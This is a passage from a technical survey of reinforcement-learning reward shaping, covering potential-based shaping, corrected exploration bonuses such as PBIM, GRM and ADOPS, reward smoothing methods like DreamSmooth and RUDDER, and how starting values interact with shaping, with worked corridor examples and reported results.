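The method adds no outside knowledge. In the corridor, an agent with a table of zeros has a potential of zero everywhere, so it receives no bonus until it first enters cell 5. The method can affect how quickly the agent learns from a success, but in a case like this it can't help the agent find the goal.

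The main test added the shaping to a deep Q-network on 40 Atari games, with 10 million steps of training per run. Shaping raised scores by more than 10% in 21 games, more than doubled them in 5, and hurt performance in 6. The median score, on a scale where human play is 100%, rose from 45% to 60%. The per-game gains probably overstate the benefit, because the researchers tried six non-zero values of η in every game and reported the best, while the unshaped baseline had one setting. Each setting had only five runs, so some of the gains may be due to chance. The method also improved learning on a simulated pendulum, where results depended less on η.

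The convergence proof doesn't cover the settings that worked best. With γ = 0.99, as in the Atari games, it covers η only up to about 0.005, but the best overall value was about 2. In a 7 × 7 grid with γ = 0.8, learning converged fastest with η at about three times the proved limit, taking roughly 20% fewer updates than without shaping.

Part of the gain may simply come from a higher effective learning rate. According to another result in the paper, for a basic rule that learns state values, shaping with η has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by 1 + η. Setting η = 2 therefore triples the effective learning rate. The equivalence isn't exact for the Atari learner, but all the Atari runs used the same nominal learning rate. A comparison with an unshaped learner at a higher rate would show how much the potential itself contributes.

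### Exploration bonuses that the agent pays back

If an agent has never received the task reward, its designer can reward it for reaching unfamiliar states. Such rewards are called intrinsic motivation. In a small environment, a program can count visits to each state and reduce the bonus with each return. For camera images, random network distillation (RND) trains one neural network to predict the output of another, whose weights are random and fixed. The bonus is the prediction error, which is larger for unfamiliar images.

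These bonuses shrink with experience, but they aren't potential-based, because no later penalty cancels them out. They can therefore change the optimal policy. In the "noisy TV" problem, an agent rewarded for surprise stays in front of a screen whose random images never become predictable. RND is less vulnerable to this, but it can make agents seek out risk once the easy bonuses have run out.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, let the agent collect its bonuses as usual and then take them all back at the end. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), replaces the bonus on the last of N steps with

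−[F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ]

where F₀, F₁ and so on are the earlier bonuses. The divisions undo the discount, so the discounted total for the episode is exactly zero. In a five-move episode with γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 on the first move leads to a charge of 1/0.9⁴ ≈ 1.52 on the fifth.

Any sequence of bonuses can be written as differences of potentials. If Uₜ is the discounted total of the bonuses from step t onwards, then the bonus at step t is Fₜ = Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁, which is a difference of potentials with Φₜ = −Uₜ. Only the potential at the end of the episode needs adjusting, and the program never has to calculate Uₜ.

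The guarantee requires that episodes end and that bonuses don't depend on the agent's later actions. Visit counts and RND meet the second condition, but empowerment doesn't, because it values a state by how much the agent's future actions could influence what happens next.

Because the bonuses and the penalty always add up to zero, the bonuses help only until the agent learns to expect the penalty, so PBIM delays it until the last step. However, a large final penalty may at first teach the agent to avoid the states where episodes end, including those near the goal. A normalised version subtracts the average bonus at each step, so that the final penalty is zero on average.

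Forbes and colleagues tested both versions in DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door to reach the goal. The bonus for visiting a state was α/n, where n is the number of visits to that state within the episode. Each cell in the table gives the training time until the agent reliably reached the goal, in millions of steps, followed in brackets by the average episode length after that.

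| Bonus size and discount | No bonus | Plain bonus | PBIM, not normalised | PBIM, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | 2.95 (35.9) | 1.46 (37.3) | 2.29 (37.1) | 1.67 (36.4) |
| α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | never | 2.88 (60.5) | never | 1.67 (51.8) |
| α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | never | 6.07 (62.0) | never | 1.26 (51.2) |

With the two larger bonuses, normalised PBIM learned faster than the plain bonus and found shorter routes. With the smallest bonus, which rarely changes the optimal policy, the plain bonus was faster. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in easy environments the agent may learn about the final deduction before it solves the task, and so stop exploring too early. The version without normalisation has the same theoretical guarantee but failed in two of the three settings.

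In a second task, the agent had to walk along a cliff edge without falling. RND alone kept it from reaching the goal, but adding normalised PBIM to correct the bonus let it do as well as an agent without any bonus. On a cliff 50 cells long, the agent with normalised PBIM earned significantly more reward than the one without a bonus, but none of the agents settled on a reliable route.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, 2024) extends the idea to generalized reward matching (GRM), which can subtract a bonus earlier or in parts. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, the amounts subtracted for each bonus must add up to the whole bonus by the end of the episode, after adjusting for the discount, and none may be subtracted before the bonus is given. One family of GRM methods subtracts each bonus after D steps or at the end of the episode, whichever comes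 first. A delay of zero cancels the bonus immediately, and a delay as long as the episode gives PBIM. Forbes proves that GRM covers all potential-based shaping, and reports that PBIM and GRM both kept agents from settling on poor policies in DoorKey and cliff walking.

### Montezuma's Revenge

These corrections stop working when episodes are long. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent rarely scores without an exploration bonus, an episode can last 4,500 steps. With γ = 0.99 for the bonuses, undoing the discount over that many steps multiplies the first bonus by more than 10¹⁹. For the longest possible DoorKey episode, which is 640 steps, the factor is about 620.

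*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reports rewards of this size in training. The PBIM agents almost immediately settled on a single action, standing still, and never scored. Each PBIM version was run only once, but the failure follows from the arithmetic. GRM worked best with a delay of one step, the shortest non-zero delay tested, but both its normalised and plain versions still did significantly worse than uncorrected RND over ten runs each.

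The same experiments included a variant of PIES that reduces the exploration bonus to zero by the middle of training. It did well at first, then did worse as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. Removing the bonus restores the original objective, but this agent still needed the bonus to keep scoring.

The paper's own method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), adjusts a bonus only when the bonus would otherwise change which actions are best. The agent estimates future task reward and future bonuses separately. If an action is worse than the current policy on task reward alone, ADOPS lowers its bonus just enough to keep it worse overall. If the action is at least as good on task reward, ADOPS raises its bonus wherever the action would otherwise be worse overall.

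In its ideal form, ADOPS compares each action with the optimal policy. In the corridor with a bonus of 1 for every step right, finishing from cell 4 is worth 2, the task reward plus one bonus. Stepping left and then walking straight to the goal is worth 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.52. ADOPS therefore subtracts slightly more than 0.52 from the reward for the step left. Going back and forth forever is then also worth slightly less than 2, so finishing is the best choice again.

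Unlike PBIM and GRM, ADOPS works even when episodes never end or bonuses depend on later actions. It can also leave a bonus intact if the bonus doesn't change which policies are best. For example, if the bonus repeats the task reward, ideal ADOPS makes no change, whereas GRM would subtract the bonus later. This is consistent with the converse theorem for potential-based shaping because ADOPS uses information about the values in the particular task.

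That information is also the method's weak point, because the proof for the practical version starts from the true values of the current policy, while a real agent has only estimates. The proof also assumes that training settles on a "stable" policy, meaning that changing one action in one state never gives a policy the agent would clearly prefer. Since the estimates are poor early on, a variant called ADOPES starts with the plain bonus and phases in the correction.

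All the ADOPS variants ended with significantly higher scores than PIES, GRM and PBIM. Only ADOPES scored significantly higher than uncorrected RND (p = 0.038, 20 runs per method). This is modest evidence that the correction improves on a plain exploration bonus, since three variants were tested in a single game.

### Potentials over what the agent knows

All these corrections preserve the policy that is best for an agent that already knows the environment and so has no reason to explore. Lidayan and colleagues (2025), whose work Bahrpeyma summarises, instead analyse bonuses for an agent that is still learning. They use a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which the state includes the agent's knowledge as well as its physical situation. A solution specifies what to do after every possible history of experience, including when to explore, so it amounts to a learning algorithm.

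The potential φ is now a function of the history h, and the bonus at step t is

γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

In the corridor, φ could be the number of different cells the agent has entered since training began. With γ = 0.9, an agent that has entered three cells gets 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6 for entering a fourth, and 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3 for going back to one of the three. A potential over cells alone can't make this distinction, because it doesn't record which cells the agent has entered.

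Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a state in this process into the value of the information the agent could still gather and the value of its physical situation given what it knew beforehand. A bonus helps when it steers the agent towards more of either. This split describes exploration bonuses and conventional shaping in the same terms, since a novelty bonus mainly tracks the value of information and a distance potential mainly tracks the value of the physical situation.

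Their strongest result concerns meta-reinforcement learning, in which training over many tasks produces a learning algorithm. The best algorithm under the altered reward is also the best for the original problem if and only if the bonus is potential-based over the enlarged state. For ordinary reinforcement learning, they prove a weaker result. If φ is bounded and increases during training, then for any margin ε, after some point in training the best policy under the shaped reward falls short of the best task return by at most ε. A bounded quantity that only rises must eventually level off, so a noisy television could raise φ noticeably only for a while.

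## Smoothing a reward over time and over space

Unlike shaping, smoothing changes the task reward itself. Spreading a reward over time can help an agent predict rewards or divide credit among its actions. Spreading it over space can help the agent find the target.

### Why a reward model misses rare rewards

In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns a world model, which predicts the state that follows an action, and a reward model, which predicts the reward. It can then practise on imagined sequences of actions. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2024) found that the reward model often limits what such an agent can learn. DreamerV3, one of the strongest such systems at the time, learns the value of its actions only from predicted rewards, so a reward that the model fails to predict has no effect on the agent's behaviour. TD-MPC learns its Q-values from real experience but still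 uses predicted rewards for planning.

In one task, a robot arm pushes a block into a bin and gets a large reward on the step when the block first touches the bin. The camera images don't show the exact moment of contact, and people have trouble finding it in them too. Lee and colleagues suspect that when the timing is this unclear, the usual training loss, squared error, pushes the model towards predicting no reward. Suppose a reward of 1 comes at step 10. A model that predicts 1 at step 11 instead is wrong by 1 at both steps, so its total squared error is 2, while a model that predicts 0 at every step has a total of 1.

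This argument is incomplete because a model can spread its prediction over several steps. If four steps look alike and the reward is equally likely to fall on each, predicting 0.25 on all four gives an expected squared error of 0.75, compared with 1 for predicting zero. With absolute error, zero is the best prediction because it is the median, as each step has no reward three times out of four. In the experiments, absolute error made the agent significantly worse, and smoothing helped with every loss the researchers tried.

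They also tested whether the model had too few examples or was too small. Ensuring that half of its training sequences contained a rare reward helped, but the agent still learned more slowly than with smoothing. Enlarging the reward model from four layers of 768 units to six layers of 1,280 made almost no difference.

### Three kernels

A smoothing kernel is a list of weights w_k that add up to 1. The program gives the share w_k of each reward k steps later, or earlier if k is negative. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, a reward of 1 at step 10 becomes 0.25 at step 9, 0.5 at step 10 and 0.25 at step 11. If the model predicts this pattern one step late, its squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.375 for predicting zero throughout, so smoothing has made a near miss better than no prediction.

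Lee and colleagues compared three kernels. The Gaussian kernel is bell-shaped, with a standard deviation σ of 3 steps in the main experiments. The uniform kernel spreads the reward equally over 9 steps. Both move part of the reward to earlier steps and part to later ones. The third kernel, an exponential moving average (EMA), only moves reward later. With its parameter α at 0.3, 0.7 of the reward stays on its original step, and the following steps receive 0.21, 0.063 and so on.

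Smoothing takes one extra line of code. When an episode ends, the program smooths the list of rewards and then stores the episode in the replay buffer. It can move a reward to an earlier step because the whole episode has already been recorded. The reward model trains only on the smoothed rewards, and the agent never receives the original ones.

### Where smoothing helped and where it hurt

The main tests used four tasks with rare, large rewards. In RoboDesk, a robot arm has to complete three manipulations in order, and in Hand, a robot hand has to turn a block to a series of orientations. In both tasks, the agent earns 300 for each completed stage, plus small rewards at every step for getting closer. In Earthmoving, a wheel loader picks up rocks and dumps them into a truck. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game that gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent unlocks each of 22 achievements.

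Gaussian and uniform smoothing made DreamerV3 learn significantly faster and perform better in the first three tasks. Without smoothing, the RoboDesk agent learned the first manipulation and then got stuck, because its reward model didn't reliably detect the completion of the second. The Earthmoving agent trained without smoothing often dropped its rocks outside the truck. The results varied little with kernel width, though each method had only three runs per task. On seven control tasks and six Atari games where rewards are easier to predict, smoothing made little difference.

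In the Hand task, smoothing also helped TD-MPC and a third system, MBPO. Neither could consistently complete the first rotation without it. MBPO also needed to start with 100 episodes from a trained DreamerV3 agent.

In Crafter, however, DreamerV3 scored lower with Gaussian smoothing than without it, even though smoothing improved the detection of rewards for 15 of the 19 events that the agents ever reached. Lee and colleagues suspected that the model was predicting rewards where none came (false positives). They tried one-sided uniform kernels, each five steps long. The kernel that only moved rewards later scored best, followed by the symmetric kernel and then the kernel that only moved rewards earlier. When a reward moves earlier, the model has to predict an event that may never happen, and Crafter has many possible events.

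Smoothing negative rewards can also cause problems. *Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports that smoothing helped in most environments but was harmful in the most complex one, Hard Move (8), where smoothed negative rewards led the agent towards the states that carried them. The paper also warns that smoothing too early in training can make the agent learn an inaccurate reward function.

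### Whether smoothing preserves the goal

A reward r at step t adds γᵗr to the return. After smoothing, its shares together add

Σ w_k γᵗ⁺ᵏ r = γᵗr · Σ w_k γᵏ

With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ and γ = 0.9, the last sum is ¼/0.9 + ½ + ¼ × 0.9 ≈ 1.003. This factor is the same for every reward, so smoothing multiplies every policy's return by about 1.003 and doesn't change which policy is best. The calculation requires the whole kernel to fit inside the episode.

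When a reward falls on the last step of an episode, no later step exists to receive its final quarter. If the program drops that quarter, the reward keeps only ¼/0.9 + ½ ≈ 0.778 of its value. Suppose an agent can open one of two doors. The first gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The second gives 0.9, and the episode continues for a few steps without further reward. The first door has the higher task reward, but after smoothing it is worth only 0.778, while the second is worth 0.9 × 1.003 ≈ 0.902. This matters for sparse goals because reaching the goal often ends the episode.

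A designer can avoid the error by giving the leftover share on the last step and multiplying each share by γ⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of steps the share actually moves. Each share then keeps its original discounted value, and the episode's total is exact.

The published code of Lee and colleagues does neither. For the Gaussian and uniform kernels, it repeats the last reward past the end of the episode, and smoothing spreads these copies back into the episode. For the EMA kernel, it drops any part of a reward that smoothing would move past the end. The table gives the total undiscounted weight of a reward of 1.

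| Kernel and setting | Well inside the episode | On the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 3 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Uniform over 9 steps | 1 | 1.67 |
| EMA, α = 0.3 | 1 | 0.70 |

With the uniform kernel, a reward on the last step counts two and a half times as much as one a step earlier. The earlier reward loses part of its weight past the end of the episode and has no copies to make up for the loss. Without discounting, an agent would choose a final reward of 1 over a reward of 1.5 in the middle of the episode. The EMA kernel has the opposite bias. With γ = 0.9, a final reward of 1 is worth about as much as a reward of 0.73 in the middle. These errors probably mattered little in RoboDesk, Hand and Earthmoving, where episodes have a fixed length and large rewards can come in the middle.

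The paper contains two optimality theorems, both for weights corrected for discounting. The first covers kernels that only move rewards later, provided that the state includes the history of the episode. In the proof, the smoothed reward is treated as potential-based shaping, where the potential is minus the amount that the agent has earned but not yet received. Like any potential, it must be 0 when the episode ends, so the agent must have received everything it earned by then, a condition that the EMA code breaks.

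The second theorem's conclusion is correct for episodes with no rewards near either end. The theorem is meant to cover every kernel, and its proof relies on smoothing leaving each episode's discounted total unchanged. But the proof does not account for the formula also filling in missing steps by repeating the first and last rewards, which can change the total.

Smoothing can cause problems for an agent that learns from a reward model, even when it preserves each episode's total reward exactly. A reward that has moved earlier depends on what the agent did next, and the model can only predict its average over past behaviour. Suppose the six-cell corridor uses weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, and the program adds the leftover quarter to the last step. A successful episode then gives 0.25 for entering cell 4 and 0.75 for entering cell 5. If the agent walks straight to the goal in every stored episode,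 the model learns to predict 0.25 for entering cell 4, whatever the agent does afterwards.

The agent can now imagine stepping back from cell 4 and entering it again. If the model predicts nothing for the step back, repeating this forever is worth 0.9 × 0.25 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 1.18, while finishing is worth 0.75, so the imagined agent circles in front of the goal like the bicycle. When the agent tries this in the real corridor, it earns nothing, and the new episodes lower the reward the model predicts for entering cell 4. Finishing becomes the better choice once fewer than about 63% of the stored entries into cell 4 lead straight to the goal. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that kernels that use future rewards have no guarantee in this setting, and report that the reward models in their experiments adapted as the policy changed.

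### Spreading the return over a whole episode

A kernel a few steps wide can't help much when the reward arrives hundreds of steps after the action that led to it. *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2020) spreads the reward over whole episodes instead. It replaces the reward for taking action a in state s with a guidance reward, the average return of all past episodes that included that action in that state.

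In their example, the agent first chooses a₁ or a₂, then a₃ or a₄. The sequence a₁a₄ returns 3, and the other three sequences return 1. If the agent has tried each sequence equally often, the guidance rewards are 2 for a₁, 1 for a₂, 1 for a₃ and 2 for a₄. The best sequence now has the highest guidance reward at both steps.

Averaging can also lead the agent to choose a worse sequence. If a₁a₃ instead gave 0, a₁a₄ gave 3, and both sequences that begin with a₂ gave 2, the guidance rewards would be 1.5 for a₁, 2 for a₂, 1 for a₃ and 2.5 for a₄. The agent would then choose a₂a₄ and get 2, although a₁a₄ would give 3. The average for a₁ is low because the agent often followed it with a₃. Continued exploration can correct this, because once the agent usually chooses a₄, most new attempts at a₁ return 3 and raise its average. However, Gangwani and colleagues warn that if the agent's behaviour gets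 stuck in one region, misleading guidance rewards may keep it there.

In practice, the method rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and updates the averages as training continues. With neural networks, it labels each stored move with the return of the episode it came from and relies on the network to average over similar moves. The main experiments used simulated walking robots that received their whole reward at the end of an episode. TD3, a standard method for continuous actions, scored 235 on the one-legged Hopper with the delayed reward and 2,981 with guidance rewards. On Half-Cheetah, its score rose from −123 to 6,844. All scores are averages over five runs.

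These tasks had delayed rewards, but every episode ended with an informative score. In the corridor, an agent that has never reached cell 5 has only returns of 0 to average, so guidance rewards give it no direction. Gangwani and colleagues make the same distinction between exploration and credit assignment, and suggest combining their method with an exploration bonus.

RUDDER, the redistribution method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, gives more credit to actions that changed the expected outcome. They prove that a redistribution leaves no expected reward for later steps exactly when the average reward for each action equals the change in Q-value since the previous action:

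Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

In the corridor with a limit of five moves, a coin-flipping agent has a 1/16 chance of success after one step right. Further steps right raise the chance to 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The redistributed rewards for a direct walk are therefore 1/16, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, which add up to 1. If the agent steps left on its third move, its chance falls from 1/8 to 0, so it receives −1/8 and its total returns to 0. At every point, the expected sum of future rewards is zero, so the agent can compare the actions in a state by averaging their immediate rewards, without passing values back one cell at a time.

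The agent doesn't know these Q-values, so RUDDER trains a recurrent neural network, which can remember earlier steps, to predict the episode's final return at each step. The redistributed reward for a step is the change in the prediction from the previous step. If the last prediction is wrong, a correction at the end of the episode makes the redistributed rewards add up to the true return.

The RUDDER paper compares its method with several forms of potential-based shaping in a grid where only the first two moves matter. The correct moves give a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at step 20, while any others give 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER learned significantly faster, and its advantage grew with the delay. The paper's explanation is that potential-based shaping leaves the original delayed reward in place, whereas RUDDER redistributes the reward, which removes the delay.

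The gains were smaller on 52 Atari games, where the researchers added RUDDER to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. Adding RUDDER led to faster learning than PPO alone in 32 games and a higher final score in 29, with three runs per game. The clearest improvements came in games with long delays, such as Bowling. Arjona-Medina and colleagues add that the network has trouble with very long sequences, can produce spurious rewards, and may not be worth its training time when rewards are prompt.

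*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) smooths predictions in a similar way for language models. A reward model for text usually learns to score finished answers, and its scores for unfinished ones mean little. The method adds a penalty for differences between intermediate scores and the final score, and another for abrupt changes between neighbouring scores. With the first penalty, the best intermediate score is the expected final score given the text so far. RUDDER's network estimates the same kind of quantity, so the change from one score to the next could serve as a redistributed reward.

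### When no episode succeeds

Every method so far in this section needs some reward to spread, because smoothing an episode of zeros over time gives zeros again. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SLOPE* on simulated robot arms that received 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. They added Gaussian smoothing with σ = 8 to MoDem, a model-based method that starts from a few demonstrations, and found no significant gain. This doesn't contradict the earlier results from RoboDesk, Hand and Earthmoving. Those tasks also gave the agent small rewards for getting closer, which helped it find the large rewards, and smoothing made the large rewards easier to predict.

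SLOPE replaces smoothing with a learned potential, which is the agent's own value estimate, as in bootstrapped reward shaping. The estimate comes from a slowly changing copy of the value network, and the reward model learns to predict the shaped reward. If the potential were exactly V* in the corridor, every step right would have a shaped reward of 0, and a step left from cell 2 would have 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 ≈ −0.15. A planner could then detect a wrong move immediately, even if the goal were too far away to appear in its imagined sequences.

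Early in training, most attempts fail and the estimated values stay close to zero. SLOPE therefore makes the estimates slightly optimistic by weighting errors by 0.55 when the estimate is too low and by 0.45 when it is too high. If an action succeeds one time in ten, the best estimate rises from 0.10 to about 0.12.

The potential-based shaping theorem covers the potential while it stays fixed, but it doesn't cover this optimism, which also affects the values the agent plans with. An action with a guaranteed value of 0.11 is better than a one-in-ten chance of 1, yet the optimistic estimate ranks the guaranteed action lower. Li and colleagues note that optimism may also encourage risky behaviour in hazardous regions the agent hasn't visited.

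In their comparison on the ManiSkill3 robot tasks, SLOPE succeeded in 92% of trials on average, DEMO³ in 74% and MoDem in 55%. DEMO³ rewards hand-defined stages of each task. TD-MPC2, the model-based learner that these methods build on, never succeeded on its own. The other three had between 5 and 100 demonstrations per task, which provided the first successes. When the researchers tested SLOPE's parts separately on two tasks, the potential accounted for much of the improvement. Optimism raised the final success rate in one task and mainly sped up learning in the other.

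SLOPE also learned some fully sparse tasks without demonstrations, while TD-MPC2 stayed near zero. On a real robot arm, after about an hour of training with human corrections, SLOPE grasped a cube in 65% of 20 trials, compared with 35% for MoDem.

### Widening the target

Smoothing over space can give the agent a signal before its first success. A common tool is the tolerance function, which the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks, uses to build many of its rewards. It returns 1 inside a target range and falls gradually outside it. The designer chooses a margin m and the value v that the function should have at that distance from the range. For a bell-shaped decline, the reward at distance x from the range is

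v^((x/m)²)

With v = 0.1, an agent halfway across the margin receives 0.1^0.25 ≈ 0.56, so its reward reflects its progress. An agent far beyond the margin still receives almost nothing.

This works best when episodes continue after the agent reaches the target, because the agent then gets the most reward by staying there. If reaching the target ends the episode, the widened reward can make the agent stay near the target without entering it. In the corridor, suppose entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while entering cell 4 gives 0.5 and entering cell 3 gives 0.25. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent in cell 4 gets a return of 1 by finishing, but (0.25 + 0.9 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 3.68 by stepping back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever.

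Obstacles can cause the same problem in tasks that never end. Suppose an agent stands halfway across the margin, and a wall blocks the direct route to the target. The detour takes six steps with no reward, and then the agent can collect 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, staying put returns 0.56 × 10 = 5.6, while taking the detour returns 0.9⁶ × 10 ≈ 5.3. Under the original reward, staying put returns 0. Using the bump as a potential would avoid this problem, because potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy.

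### How the width affects learning time

The pursuit model of Vastola and Rajan, in which an agent chooses velocities so as to stop near a target, gives an exact account of how the target's width affects learning. The agent learns by REINFORCE, with random variation in its movements. In the simplest case the target stays in one place, and the time needed to learn to reach it is

t = 1/(2ηgβ) · (2π/β)^(D/2) · [Ei(βd²/2) − Ei(ε²/2)]

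Here η is the learning rate, g the overall size of the reward, D the number of spatial dimensions and d the agent's initial distance from the target. The effective width of the target is 1/√β, which combines the width of the bump with the spread of the agent's random movements. Learning counts as complete when the remaining error falls to ε, measured in effective widths. Ei is the exponential integral, which is close to eˣ/x for large x. The formula ignores the model's small penalty for effort.

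When the starting point is far from the target, the exponent is half the squared ratio of distance to width. The table gives the time the agent takes to bring its average endpoint within 0.1 of the target, in one dimension with η = g = 1. Time is in the model's units, not episodes.

| Effective width | Start 4 from the target | Start 6 from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 558 | 4.9 million |
| 2 | 111 | 341 |
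| 3 | 288 | 402 |
| 4 | 638 | 780 |

For the agent that starts 6 away, doubling the width from 1 to 2 cuts the learning time by a factor of about 14,000. Widening it further slows learning again. The model keeps the area under the bump constant, so a wider bump has a lower peak and a gentler slope near the target. If the designer raises g to keep the peak height constant, as a tolerance function does, the times for widths 2, 3 and 4 become 171, 134 and 195. The best width still depends on how far the agent starts from the target.

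Extra dimensions make the search much harder. When the width is 1, an agent that starts 4 away along one axis needs 558 units of time, while an agent that starts 4 away along each of two axes needs about 1.9 million.

The number of steps in an episode doesn't appear in the formula. Splitting the movement into more steps gives the agent more velocities to learn, but at first only their average matters, because it determines the endpoint. Once the agent reliably reaches the target, it evens out its velocities to save effort. This second phase can take longer than the final approach to the target, but its error shrinks exponentially however many steps there are. Delay therefore slows learning comparatively little in this model.

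Changing the amount of exploration can also avoid the exponential slowdown. Vastola and Rajan derive a schedule that keeps the effective width equal to the remaining distance until the agent is within one bump width of the target. Learning time then grows with the cube of the initial distance. For a bump of width 1 and a start 6 away, their formula gives a learning time of about 303 instead of 4.9 million. The schedule requires knowing the target's distance and, in more than one dimension, its direction. They found a similar effect without a schedule when the target's position varies widely between episodes and the agent observes features that predict it. Learning then temporarily makes the agent's endpoints more variable.

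The result on delay depends on several simplifications. The agent chooses its velocities without seeing the results of earlier moves, and each time step has its own parameters in a linear policy. The equations describe average updates over an unlimited number of episodes, so they contain no random noise. At a distance of six widths, the reward is about 15 billionths of its peak. That signal still affects the equations, but a real learner with a limited number of episodes would almost never detect it.

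Noise is also one of the main reasons delay slows ordinary learning. An agent that learns from whole returns has to separate the effect of one action from the effects of all later ones. Bootstrapping methods have a different problem, which the model also leaves out. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates these methods need to correct their initial estimates can grow exponentially with the delay.

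## Whether shaping makes learning faster, and when it fails

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but the agent still has to find one of them. For tabular Q-learning with any bounded potential, the convergence theorem guarantees that learning converges, and policy invariance guarantees that the resulting policy is optimal for the original task. The choice of potential therefore affects only how fast the agent learns. With a neural network, learning may not converge or may settle on a poor policy, so the potential can also affect whether learning converges and which policy it reaches.

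### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Take two Q-learning agents that go through the same sequence of moves. One starts with the table Q₀ and receives the shaping bonus. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task reward. Wiewiora proved that both agents change their tables by the same amount after every move. When the first agent moves from s to s', its error term is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

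Regrouping the terms gives

r + γ max [Q(s', a') + Φ(s')] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

This is the second agent's error term, so the second table always stays exactly Φ(s) above the first.

The two agents also behave alike if their rule for choosing actions depends only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. Such rules, which Wiewiora calls advantage-based, include the greedy rule, the ε-greedy rule and the Boltzmann rule, which makes an action exponentially more likely as its Q-value rises. A rule based on absolute values, such as exploring whenever the highest Q-value is below 0.5, would make the two agents behave differently. The result also holds for other temporal-difference methods, but not for potentials that change during training.

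A fixed potential therefore has the same effect on learning as changing the starting values. If the values are stored in a table, the designer can initialize them to Φ and leave the reward alone. Starting values are hard to set state by state in a neural network, so the shaping bonus is more practical there.

A perfect potential makes learning much faster in the corridor. With Φ = V*, as in the SLOPE example, steps right earn a shaped reward of 0 and steps left earn a negative one, from −0.066 for bumping into the wall in cell 0 to −0.19 for stepping back from cell 4. The best achievable shaped return is 0 from every cell, so the agent can judge an action by its immediate reward alone. The earlier Q-learning agent, which breaks ties by going left, needed about 2.9 million moves to reach the goal for the first time. With this potential, and ignoring random actions, it tries going left once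 in each cell, finds it worse than 0, and reaches the goal on its 14th move.

An agent that learns from whole returns, as in REINFORCE, benefits much less from the same bonus. If the potential is 0 wherever an episode stops, shaping changes the return from step t onwards by −Φ(sₜ), whichever action the agent takes at step t. This can make the updates less noisy, but it doesn't change them on average. In the corridor, an episode that fails after many steps to the right gets the same shaped return from cell 0 as one that fails after bumping into the wall. The bonus guides the agent only if the learner judges actions from less than the full episode, for example by bootstrapping.

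Citing earlier research, Wiewiora also warned that if an agent's starting values are below the true values, it may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. In deterministic environments, optimistic starting values reduce this to polynomial time. An unsuitable potential can therefore make the search slower than using no potential.

### Starting too high or too low

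Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how the shaped reward affects an agent's first moves. Suppose every entry in the Q-table starts at q. When the agent first tries an action, the entry for that action rises if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)q and falls if it is smaller. The agent then tends to repeat actions whose entries rose and avoid those whose entries fell.

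With Φ = V* in the corridor and q = 1, the threshold is 0.1. Every entry falls, whether the agent steps left or right, so the agent has to try the actions repeatedly to tell them apart. With q = −1, the threshold is −0.1. Bumping into the wall in cell 0 earns −0.066, so its entry rises, and an agent that tries this action first keeps repeating it until a random action moves it out of the cell. Any q between −0.656 and 0 gives every first update the correct sign.

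Müller and Kudenko found the same sensitivity in a 25-by-25 grid. Even with V* as the potential, agents whose tables started at 1 or −1 did not converge within 100,000 steps, while those that started at 0 converged quickly.

Instead of changing the table, a designer can shift the potential by a constant, b/(γ − 1), in every state except the terminal ones. This adds b to the reward for every ordinary step and doesn't change which states the potential favours. If the usual task reward per step is r, the choice

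b = (1 − γ)q − r

removes the mismatch between the rewards and the starting values. The price comes at the end of the episode. The terminal potential has to stay at 0, so the last step receives an extra b/(1 − γ). With a task reward of −1 per step, q = 0 and γ = 0.95, b is 1 and the last step earns an extra 20, whether the agent has reached the goal or run out of time.

In a grid world with a reward only at the goal, the agents learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when the shift matched the starting values. With a reward of −1 per step, the matching shift was again the only one that helped, but some of the five runs converged quickly and others did not converge at all. In the failed runs, the agent kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time, because of the large final bonus.

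The deep Q-network showed a similar pattern on two standard control tasks. In Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of −1 and a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, b = 1 gave the best policies, as the formula predicts for starting values near 0. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright, shifts of zero or below sped up learning and positive shifts kept scores close to zero. With γ = 0.99, a shift of b = 1 adds 100 to the reward for the step on which the pole falls.

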